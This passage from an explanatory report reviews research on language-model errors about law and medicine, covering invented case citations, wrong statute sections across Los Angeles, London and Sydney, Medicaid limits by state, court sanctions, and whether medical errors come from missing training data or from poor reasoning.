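The other five tasks had no such records, so the researchers asked each question twice, with some randomness in the answers, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so this gives a minimum error rate, which was 63% for central holdings. The method misses every case in which a model gives the same wrong answer twice. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) later checked 300 of these holdings by hand and confirmed only 42 as correct.

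Models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court and the most about district courts. Part of this gap comes from a question in which Dahl and colleagues asked which court had decided a case. The question included the case's citation, which names the series of volumes that printed it. One series covers only the Supreme Court, but another covers 13 appeals courts and a third covers 94 district courts, so lower courts are harder to guess from the citation. However, the pattern also appeared in the other tasks.

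Among individual appeals courts, models did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits, which include California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine respectively. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's standing among lawyers is therefore a poor guide to how well a model has learned its cases. It is unknown whether the D.C. Circuit's cases also appear less often in training data.

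Dahl and colleagues measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases with PageRank, which gives a case a high score if other highly scored cases cite it. In three of the four models, errors fell sharply only above about the 90th percentile of prominence, while Llama 2 showed no such drop. Models were most accurate on cases from 1953 to 1969 and least accurate on the oldest and newest ones. They may have done worse on new decisions because these have had less time to attract commentary.

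Because developers train models on American court opinions, as Dahl and colleagues note, these errors probably don't come from opinions that were completely missing from the training data. A district court opinion may have appeared there only once or twice, or the model may have learned it and failed to recall it.

When models named the wrong author for a Supreme Court opinion, they tended to name the same few justices. Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

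### False premises and misplaced confidence

People who research an unfamiliar area of law often start from a mistaken belief. Dahl and colleagues therefore asked the models about dissents that the named judge had never written, and about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled cases that were never overruled. The answers often accepted the false premise, especially on the overruling question. Llama 2's answers almost always rejected it, but often by wrongly denying that a real case or judge existed.

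Newer models have a related problem, in that they often pick a legal holding when none of those listed is right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case's holding left blank, and asked them to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 items, he replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six chatbot-style models still picked a holding in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini, from 2024) of those items. Most of the six were small, cheap models, and Demir used low reasoning settings, so the leading models may be more cautious. The task also tests reading more than stored knowledge.

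Dahl and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

Calibration was also worse on questions about lower courts, which suggests that the models' confidence didn't fall as much as their accuracy did for more obscure courts.

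### What has changed since 2023

All four models tested in *Large Legal Fictions* date from 2023, so its error rates are of little use for judging current ones. No one seems to have repeated its 14 tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) write that models have improved greatly since 2023, but that court filings by prominent law firms contained invented material as recently as April 2026.

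In another experiment, the closest to a follow-up, Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 case citations, counting one as a hallucination if no such case existed or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

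These rates are far lower than Dahl and colleagues' partly because the task is easier. A model drafting a document can choose cases it knows well, whereas Dahl and colleagues asked about cases picked at random. GPT-3.5 mostly chose landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, but the median for one version of GPT-4o was only 105. A preference for obscure cases therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also didn't count it as an error when a model cited real cases for points they don't support, so the true error rates are higher.

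*Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint!*, a preliminary student paper by Murphy, tested the same kind of task with state law. Murphy had five OpenAI models write 1,500 Massachusetts complaints about housing, child custody and negligence. He chose state law partly because he expected models to know widely repeated federal cases better. GPT-5.1 invented 5.6% of the cases it cited, close to its rate in the other experiment, so the result doesn't suggest that it was worse at state law. However, the two experiments used different prompts, and Murphy may have counted some real cases as invented because the free database he used is incomplete.

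The worst models in Murphy's study invented more than 30% of the cases they cited. GPT-5-mini was among them, even though it had often declined to answer in Kalai and colleagues' test. A model probably has less opportunity to decline when asked for a document with case citations than when asked a direct question.

### The same problem in three cities

A model's knowledge of law in different countries is hard to compare because their statutes differ in length, number and subject. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, avoided this difficulty by starting with people's problems instead of statutes. They took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit and rewrote them as short scenarios with no sign of where they came from. The scenarios were divided equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic.

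They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the models behind popular chatbots in late 2024, to treat each scenario as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, name the exact section of a law that supported the answer, and summarise that section. Two of the authors, both qualified lawyers, looked up each section and compared it with the summary. The two lawyers agreed reasonably well on the answers they both marked, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

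A summary had a major error if it was wrong in important ways or described a section that didn't exist. A minor error could be harmless. In one scenario, almost the same as the Port Ellery tenant's, a landlord had kept a deposit for 45 days. For Los Angeles, a model correctly gave the limit as 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). The lawyers marked this as a minor error, though the tenant would have received the right answer.

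The table shows the results for all three models together. The last column leaves out answers that said no written law applied.

| Place | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | "No law applies" | Error rate | Error rate without "no law" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

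Curran and colleagues counted answers of "no law applies" as free of hallucination, which could have hidden differences between the cities. But the cities rank in the same order when those answers are excluded. For Los Angeles, for example, 136 of the remaining 274 answers (0.50) contained an error. The cities differ more in their rates of major errors (0.24, 0.37 and 0.46) than in their rates of all errors.

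The comparison between models changes when answers that no law applied are excluded. Gemini gave 75 such answers out of 300, while GPT-4o gave 10 and Claude gave one. With these answers included, Gemini's error rate was 0.53, between GPT-4o's 0.52 and Claude's 0.56. Without them, Gemini's rate was 0.71, and the other two hardly changed. Many of Gemini's "no law" answers were probably wrong, since the other models nearly always cited a law for the same scenarios.

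Only 0.5% of the answers named a law that didn't exist, so nearly all the errors were wrong section numbers or wrong content attributed to a real law. Checking that the law exists would catch almost none of these errors. The pattern fits the idea that a model can learn that a statute exists and what it is about without learning what its sections contain.

Curran and colleagues asked each model each question ten times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and judged only the most common answer. That answer was less likely to be wrong when more of the ten had exactly the same wording. The rank correlation between the level of agreement and the error rate at that level was −0.89, or −0.94 for major errors alone. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at about −0.6. These figures describe groups of answers, so a model could still give the same wrong answer all ten times.

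### National law and state law

In the Sydney results, answers that cited the Fair Work Act, a federal law that applies across Australia, had an error rate of 0.394. Answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales, were all wrong to some degree. The models cited the federal act 33 times and the state act 32 times.

This looks like strong evidence that coverage affects errors, because more people have reason to write about a national law. However, one act is about jobs and the other about housing, and housing law may be harder. The error rates by subject help to separate the effect of coverage from that of difficulty.

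| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.427 | 0.480 | 0.413 |
| Family | 0.427 | 0.547 | 0.560 |
| Crime and traffic | 0.413 | 0.547 | 0.680 |
| Housing | 0.547 | 0.613 | 0.787 |

Models did worse on housing law than on employment law in every city, by 12 points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney. So the subject itself probably accounts for about a third of Sydney's gap, and something particular to Sydney for the rest. Models did about as well on employment law for Sydney as for Los Angeles, but much worse on crime and traffic, which in Australia is mostly state law. This fits the coverage explanation better than the idea that models are bad at Australian law in general.

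The 32 answers about tenancies are also weaker evidence than they seem. There were only 25 housing scenarios and three models, so many of the answers must have been about the same scenarios. A problem specific to that act, such as section numbers that models confuse, could also have affected most of them.

Curran and colleagues suggest that the size of a jurisdiction may affect how much text about its law is in models' training data. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. But models did worse on London than on Los Angeles, even though England has more people than California, so population doesn't explain the order of the three cities unless people write less per person online about English law than about Californian law.

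Models may also do better when a place keeps its law in fewer statutes. Most of the answers for Los Angeles cited California's family, civil, labour or penal code. In total, the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Fewer, larger codes may have helped with California, but they can't explain why Sydney had more errors than London.

The scenarios may also favour Los Angeles. Most of the people who post on that Reddit forum are probably American, and their problems are still American after the American terms are removed. If the original posts were in the training data, so were the replies, which would mostly have discussed American law. Curran and colleagues didn't test for this effect, which could explain some of Los Angeles's lead even if the corpus covers each jurisdiction's statutes equally well.

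In one test of American states, models did not always do better on larger states. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, asked models from 2024 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law. Without the text of the law, the models were right only 54% of the time on average. Their F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases the model finds, ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi, a smaller state.

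When Hariri and Ho gave the models relevant sections of the law, scores rose more for less populous states, with a correlation of −0.40 between population and improvement. This could mean the models had learned less about small states, but small states' laws could also be easier to search or read. None of the 2,970 other state characteristics the researchers tried predicted the improvement.

### Another state's number

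A model that lacks the rule for one place may give the rule for another, as when the chatbot tells the Port Ellery tenant "30 days". *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested this most directly, with questions about Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid's income limits vary by state. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and asked each of the 153 questions twice.

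The models got the limits for pregnant women and infants right in 48% to 68% of answers, but the limits for parents right in only 21% to 28%. They had no retrieval and did little or no reasoning before answering, so they would probably do better in ordinary use.

Many wrong answers matched another state's limit, but a match alone doesn't show where the answer came from. For each limit, the 51 jurisdictions use between 30 and 36 different values, so a wrong number will often match one by chance. A wrong number may also be an old value from the right state. One of Sonnet's answers for parents in Oklahoma, 41% of the federal poverty level, was Iowa's current limit, but it had also been Oklahoma's in 2018.

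The table shows how the number of apparent substitutions falls as other explanations are removed. It includes only answers that a model gave both times.

| What counts as another state's number | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer that matches another state's limit | 37 | 47 |
| The same, without the asked state's own limits since 2018 | 10 | 25 |
| The same, without any number in the asked state's records | 8 | 15 |

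So models seem to give one state's number for another, but much less often than a simple comparison suggests. Old values were the most common kind of repeated error for parents' limits, with 12 from Sonnet and 13 from GPT. The tenant's "30 days" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be the state's rule or Port Ellery's old one.

Feng didn't find clear evidence of what determines which wrong number a model gives. When a model gave a state's limit correctly, it was not significantly more likely to give that limit for other states, though the test was too small to rule this out. It is also unclear whether models favour the limits of larger states. Sonnet's figure for infants or pregnant women in some states can match the limits of several places. For example, the 218% it gave for Indiana is Kentucky's limit, but also New York's under a different reporting convention.

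Asking twice would often not have exposed these errors. Sonnet gave the same figure both times for 118 questions, and 51 of those figures were wrong. GPT did so for 142 questions and was wrong on 62. More than 40% of each model's repeated answers were therefore wrong, so repetition looks much less reassuring here than in Curran and colleagues' experiment. The two tests differ in many ways, one being that a short number is easier to repeat than a whole paragraph word for word.

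### Smaller and non-English jurisdictions

Models may do badly on foreign law because they have seen little about it, or because they handle its language poorly. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) separated these causes by asking models in English and Arabic about two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

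The models correctly identified which article of the GDPR covered a subject 94% to 100% of the time, but did so only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference, so the problem was the models' knowledge of the Saudi law, not their command of Arabic. The number of articles doesn't explain the gap either, since the Saudi law has 43 and the GDPR has 99.

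The models had learned something about the Saudi law. On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, compared with at most about 14% for random wrong guesses. The models also gave some wrong answers especially often, mainly articles 7 and 13. They never gave the GDPR's article number for a right that the Saudi law lacks, although they had 15 chances to do so.

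Alrajeh also included questions with no correct article, and told the models that they could say so. The models gave that answer on 89% of such questions about the GDPR but only 50% of those about the Saudi law. Recognizing that something isn't in a law requires fairly good knowledge of that law. The models did worst on questions about deadlines that appear in the Saudi regulations but not in the law itself, making up an article in six of nine answers.

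A user would have little chance of telling made-up citations from correct answers by the models' stated confidence, which averaged 0.91 for the made-up citations and 0.95 for correct answers. It was at least 0.8 for 91% of the made-up citations. Because of usage limits, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, and only 55 from Gemini. But the gap between the two laws is so large that the missing answers are unlikely to explain it.

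Case law may be harder for models than statutes in other countries too. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports on essays by older models, including OpenAI's o3. A legal expert judged 66.9% of the essays' mentions of precedents to be hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of their mentions of laws. This may be because statutes are easier to find online, and because precedents often have case numbers that, like birthdays, a model can't work out from other information.

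In India, *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that models often omitted the controlling precedents and relied instead on general principles or famous cases such as *Maneka Gandhi*. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to human candidates on some exam papers but did less well on practice and procedure. This is what one would expect if models know the landmark cases but have seen much less about how courts work day to day.

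Models can also have trouble matching rules they know to the right jurisdiction. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) described the same events to models and asked for the outcome under Chinese, Californian and German law. If a 16-year-old buys an online membership, for instance, the purchase may depend on a guardian's approval in China, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. Models often chose the right set of outcomes but failed to match each one to its legal system, and they were poor at citing the relevant law.

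However, *CrossLex* probably provides little evidence about missing text. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other AI models agreed on its answer and cited the right law. This filter would tend to remove questions about law that models in general haven't learned.

A chatbot may also give the wrong country's law when the user doesn't name the country. According to *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), the country a chatbot assumes depends partly on the language of the question. A tenant in Zurich who writes in German might therefore get a confident answer based on German law, even if the model can state the Swiss rule correctly. In that case, the error would not come from a gap in the training data.

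### Invented citations in court filings

The best-known evidence of legal errors comes from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. By October 2026, according to Demir, a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real source for something it didn't support.

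These records show that the errors do harm. Opponents and judges have to look for cases that don't exist, and courts have punished the people responsible with fines and referrals to the bar. Exaggerating real cases can also lead to penalties. Murphy describes a Michigan magistrate judge who ordered people representing themselves to pay $300 over a brief that cited only real cases, because ChatGPT had exaggerated what those cases decided. In each of these filings, someone also failed to check the citations before submitting them.

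Trackers can't measure how often models make errors, because they count only the filings in which someone found a problem, and nobody knows how many other filings people wrote with AI. The count could rise because models got worse, more people used them, or judges began to look more carefully. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 invented citations far less often than GPT-3.5, yet the number of known filings kept growing.

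The count also depends on which courts' decisions are easy to find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) takes its figures from a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin, which had 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, about 720 in federal courts and 340 in state courts. Yet state courts handle about 20 million civil cases a year, the vast majority of the national total, and Lou and Shin report that about three quarters of them involve someone without a lawyer. The federal count is therefore probably higher because federal decisions are easier to find and search, not because models know federal law less well.

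Even a complete list of hallucinated case law incidents would rarely show why a model made an error. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that most of the reports up to December 2025 didn't identify the model. Some reports named research tools that use retrieval and so don't rely on stored knowledge alone. To attribute an error to a coverage gap, one would need to know at least which model the person used, what they asked and what the model was trained on.

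Models also make errors about law that almost certainly appears many times in their training data. Liu and colleagues describe a plaintiff in Colorado who attributed a quotation to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision on judges' power to punish misconduct in litigation. Courts cite the decision very often, but it doesn't contain the quotation.

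## Errors in medicine and what causes them

Medical questions often describe a patient, so the model has to combine its knowledge of diseases and drugs with the details of that person's case. It can fail at this even if it has learned every fact it needs. Missing training data is only one possible cause of medical errors, and researchers disagree widely about how often it is the cause.

### Missing knowledge or poor use of it

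Three groups have sorted models' medical errors by cause. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians review the hallucinations that remained in models' answers. They use "medical hallucination" for any misleading medical content from a model. In *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) had experts sort the mistakes models made when checking Chinese medical texts. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases from online medical forums and had GPT-4.1 classify the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models.

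| Errors sorted | Who sorted them | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining hallucinations | Physicians | 64–72% from faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events |
| DeepSeek-R1's mistakes in checking Chinese texts | Medical experts | 76% from insufficient medical knowledge |
| Worst answers to forum cases | GPT-4.1 | 35–48% from neglecting the patient's circumstances, 22–32% from applying guidelines too broadly, about 0–8% from knowledge gaps |

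These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks depend on stored knowledge to different degrees. The first version of Kim, Jeong and colleagues' paper describes a review in which models received 20 published hospital cases and had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Most of the information they needed was in the prompt. For example, GPT-4o left a gastric bypass out of one patient's timeline, which a gap in the training data can't explain. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no hallucinations in their diagnoses, the task that depends most on stored knowledge. If the later review used similar tasks, one would expect a high share of reasoning errors.

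The reviewers in that first version also often disagreed about how to classify the errors. The average agreement between their labels was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The 64–72% figure may therefore depend a good deal on who classified the errors.

MedFact relies much more on the model's stored knowledge. It has 2,116 short texts, half of them correct and half containing one factual error, such as listing "intermittent cardiac arrest" as a symptom of varicose veins. The model has to say whether each text is wrong and identify the error, usually using only what it has learned.

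But the category of insufficient medical knowledge is very broad. It includes outdated information, confusion between similar conditions or drugs, and answers whose reasoning contradicts their verdict. Only outdated information clearly points to the training data. The texts came from a company's unpublished encyclopedia and online forums, so models probably hadn't seen them, but most of the facts are standard medicine that other sources also contain. The researchers had also discarded highly specialised texts as "esoteric". Few of the errors in that 76% therefore probably involve facts that a web crawler would have missed.

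DeepSeek-R1 also flagged far too many correct texts. It flagged 91% of the texts that contained an error, but only 55% of the texts it flagged were wrong. Half of the 2,116 texts were correct, so these figures imply that it flagged about 790 of those 1,058, or three quarters. He and colleagues call this over-criticism and found that it got worse when several copies of a model debated the answer. A model may mark a true statement as false because it lacks the relevant fact or because it tends to over-criticise.

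LiveMedBench's low figure for knowledge gaps has a different weakness, because GPT-4.1 sorted the errors and may have missed some of these gaps. It scored only 14% on the same benchmark, compared with 39% for GPT-5.2, the best model tested. A model that lacks a fact will have trouble detecting the same gap in another model, unless the scoring criteria include that fact.

The categories also overlap. Suppose a patient with poor kidney function asks about a drug, and the model gives the usual adult dose. One reviewer might say the model neglected the patient's circumstances, and another that it applied a guideline too broadly. But the model may never have learned that this drug needs a lower dose in kidney disease. In that case, the error looks like poor judgement but comes from a coverage gap, as did the "30 days" answer to the Port Ellery tenant.

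A researcher could separate these causes by asking the model directly, without mentioning a patient, whether the drug's dose depends on kidney function. If the model answers correctly when the question is worded several ways, it had the fact but failed to apply it. All three groups instead classified finished answers, so none of their percentages is a good estimate of how many medical errors come from text missing from the training data.

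### Specialties and new cases

Rathi and Radford's filtering experiment showed that models do very badly on medical questions when nearly all medical text is removed from their training data. It is harder to tell how much models are affected by ordinary differences in the amount of training text about each medical subject.

LiveMedBench tests models on 2,756 medical cases from 38 specialties, in English and Chinese, each with a reply from a verified physician. Software turns the reply into a list of criteria worth different numbers of points, and a model's score is the share of the available points it earns, after deductions for false or harmful statements. A model earns no points for leaving out something the physician said, so GPT-5.2's score of 39% doesn't mean that most of its advice was wrong.

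Models generally did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine, and worse in dentistry and oral surgery, paediatric surgery, and allergy and immunology. Yan and colleagues think this "likely reflects" how much training data exists for each field. They inferred this from the scores and did not count any text.

The inference is plausible for paediatric surgery but doubtful for the other two. Toothache and allergies are common, and much has been written about them online, though perhaps not about how specialists treat the difficult cases. Dentists and surgeons may also depend more on examining the patient, which a text-only case doesn't allow. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because the specialties average only 73 cases each and the smallest have far fewer.

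The benchmark provides better evidence about recent material because each case has a known posting date. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended (or after their release, if the developer hadn't disclosed a cut-off). To test whether missing knowledge was the reason, the researchers ran six models on the January 2026 cases with and without retrieval from medical sources. The table shows their scores in per cent.

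| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

Retrieval improved every model's score, by nearly seven points for Qwen3-14B but only 0.3 for GPT-5.2. In their introduction, Yan and colleagues say these gains confirm that current failures come from knowledge gaps, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that such gaps cause few of the worst answers. The table suggests that the small models lacked facts they needed. GPT-5.2 lost far more points for other reasons than from missing facts, unless the retrieval system often failed to find the facts the model needed.

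New cases also don't necessarily require new medical knowledge, since most people who posted in January 2026 presumably had conditions that doctors have understood for years. The drop may instead come from the older cases being too easy, because the forum threads, including the physicians' replies, could have been in a model's training data. Training data affects the score either way, but only a lack of new medical knowledge would be a coverage gap that matters to patients.

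### Rare diseases

Training data seems likely to have gaps on rare diseases. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues say that models perform well on common conditions but have severe deficits on rare ones, citing a finding that open models miss about 60% of rare diseases. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the source of that finding, didn't test common diseases for comparison or measure how much text exists about each rare one.

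Researchers searched the notes of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, for mentions of rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. This left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses of 120 diseases. The researchers then used software to extract each patient's signs and symptoms from the same notes, and prompted five open models to list the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, included 40% of the diagnoses in its lists and put 20% of them first.

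The task is very hard for reasons unrelated to training data. The average patient had 128 listed signs and symptoms, many of which probably came from other illnesses. A single sign or symptom can fit from one to more than 1,000 rare diseases, and the models had no laboratory values or scans to narrow down the possible diseases. They also did better when patients had more of the features that Orphanet, a reference database, lists for the disease. A model that had memorised the whole Orphanet entry could still miss the diagnosis in a patient who didn't fit it.

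One could test the coverage explanation with the same data by counting the PubMed articles on each of the 120 diseases and checking whether models more often identified the diseases with more articles. Smith and colleagues did something similar for scholarly topics. The comparison would need to account for how typical each patient's symptoms were, since doctors may write more about diseases that are easy to recognise.

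Results on rare diseases vary greatly with how researchers prepare the cases. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), GPT-4o included the right disease among its top five for 56.8% of simulated conversations between patients and doctors, while Llama 3.3 scored 36% on hospital records. GPT-4o also had a cleaner task, because the conversations were based on cases generated by an expert system, whose patients probably had fairly typical symptoms. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) calls earlier findings mixed and often contradictory, and argues that tidy benchmarks overstate how well models would perform in a clinic.

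Current systems can also do very well on unusual cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. The company's figures for more typical emergency cases are 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

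Journals tend to publish cases because they are unusual, so many of these cases probably involved rare diseases. But diseases covered in a leading journal are probably well described elsewhere too. The amount written about a disease may therefore predict a model's performance better than the number of people who have it. A condition with 200 known patients and 50 detailed case reports could be easier for a model than a more common one that doctors mostly describe in local clinic leaflets.

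### Whether more medical training helps

Models built for medicine often do worse than general ones, even though they are trained on more medical text. Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that the median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones. MedGemma, Google's medical model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. On LiveMedBench, a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma scored 5.9%.

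These comparisons don't separate the effect of medical training from the effects of a model's size and age. The first version of Kim, Jeong and colleagues' paper compared medical models, including two with 13 billion parameters built on early versions of Llama, with systems such as o1 and Gemini 2.0. Some of the tests also have little to do with medicine. Four of the seven tests in Med-HALT, a benchmark used in that version, require a model to match PubMed articles to their web addresses, ID numbers or titles. Doctors don't need to remember these details, which, like birthdays, can't be worked out from anything else.

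It is fairer to compare a medical model with a general model from the same family. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) and *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) make such comparisons, and MIMIC-RD and MedFact each include one. The table shows the scores in per cent. The MedFact score is F1.

| General model | Medical model | Test | General | Medical |
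|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B | Rare disease in top ten | 40.1 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical 8B | Defining medical terms | 76.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraMedical 8B | Recognising medical jargon | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | m1 32B | Finding errors in MedFact | 44.4 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | DeFineMed 7B | German medical questions | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeFineMed 7B | German medical questions | 59.1 | 64.9 |
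| Mistral Small 24B | DeFineMed 24B | German medical questions | 71.9 | 73.5 |

All three DeFineMed models improved after continued pretraining, which is further training to predict ordinary text, in this case medical web pages. The other medical models were fine-tuned on medical data, with mixed results. OpenBioLLM's large deficit comes from a partly unfair comparison, since it started from Llama 3, an older model than Llama 3.3.

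Keng and Sun looked more closely at why fine-tuning might not help. In their first test, models chose the definition of a medical term from five options, and their scores differed by only two points, which could be chance. In the second, models decided whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand. Only the medical model was wrong on 368 items, and in 367 of these it mistook an ordinary usage for jargon.

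The medical model was also more overconfident in both tests. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by the most when its confidence was high, which is when a reader is least likely to check its answers.

Keng and Sun then measured how much each internal component of the two models contributed to the right answer. Mostly the same components mattered in both, and giving less weight to some of them in the medical model closed the gap with the general one. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model used stored information more than what information it stored. But the study compared only one pair of small models, and recognising jargon is a poor test of medical knowledge because it depends on judging what other people would understand.

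Fine-tuning can also help a model use knowledge it already has. The m1 model gained more than six points on MedFact after training on 1,000 medical questions and answers, while a sister model trained on 1,000 general reasoning examples lost 13. He and colleagues take this as a sign that medical knowledge matters more than longer reasoning. But 1,000 examples can teach only a tiny part of medicine, so m1 probably learned to apply facts already stored in Qwen. XiaoYi, a medical model, narrowly scored highest of any model at finding errors in MedFact, but the company that makes it also built the benchmark.

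Doll and colleagues' results are better evidence that more text helps. They used a classifier to select medical pages from the German part of FineWeb2, a corpus of web pages, and found 5.1 billion words, about 2% of the German text. Training on this text raised the two smaller models' average scores by 6.6 and 5.8 points, but the 24-billion-parameter model's by only 1.6. Even after further adjustments, the best 7-billion-parameter medical model scored 65.3%, below the general 24-billion-parameter model's 71.9%.

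The pages came from the same public web that general models learn from, so the extra training probably strengthened facts the models had already seen. The larger model would have learned more of these facts the first time, which would explain why it gained less. This explanation also fits Gu, Lyu and colleagues' finding that small models may not learn a subject until it makes up enough of their training text. The experiment couldn't show what a model would gain from subscription-only clinical references, because FineWeb2 would have contained very little of their text.

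The commercial products OpenEvidence and UpToDate now offer AI tools based on clinical literature. About two thirds of American physicians use OpenEvidence, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and millions of clinicians rely on UpToDate. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that general models did better than these tools.

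This is only weak evidence that closed sources add little. One peer reviewer wrote that the first manuscript had "fundamental flaws that undermine the validity of its conclusions". EMARKETER points out that general models may have seen the medical exam questions during training, and that OpenAI created one of the benchmarks. OpenEvidence called the data "contaminated", partly because the researchers hadn't released the set of real questions from clinicians. Public exams also mostly cover what every doctor should know, so a model can do well on them without having read the specialist references.

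### Language and country

The drugs available and the guidelines doctors follow differ between countries. Much of the testing of models in languages other than English doesn't measure knowledge of these differences. One of the German tests that Doll and colleagues used is a machine translation of questions based on the American medical licensing exam, so a high score shows that a model can answer American exam questions in German. Metamizole, for example, is a painkiller that German doctors often prescribe but that isn't approved in the United States, so an American exam is unlikely to cover when a patient should avoid it.

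Translated tests can help separate language problems from gaps in knowledge. When He and colleagues translated the MedFact test from Chinese into English, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for finding errors rose from 62.2% to 67.5%, and the score of Doubao, a Chinese model, rose from 67.9% to 70.0%. Both versions contained the same facts, so at least some of the errors in Chinese came from trouble using stored knowledge in that language. The remaining errors could still come from missing knowledge, including knowledge about Chinese medicine that little English text covers.

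The German results also suggest that medical knowledge doesn't transfer fully between languages. BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on mainly English biomedical articles, averaged 43.6% on the German questions, below the 49.7% of a general Mistral model of the same size. Doll and colleagues think the English training text is the likely reason. But the two models started from different versions of Mistral, so the language of the extra text may not explain the whole gap.

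Researchers could test whether models have learned a country's own medical rules by adapting Alrajeh's test of data protection laws. They would ask about the same treatment under two countries' guidelines, in both countries' languages. If a model gave the wrong German dose limit, for example, they would need to check whether it was the American limit or an old German one, as with the Medicaid limits.

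## Historical records and rules that have since changed

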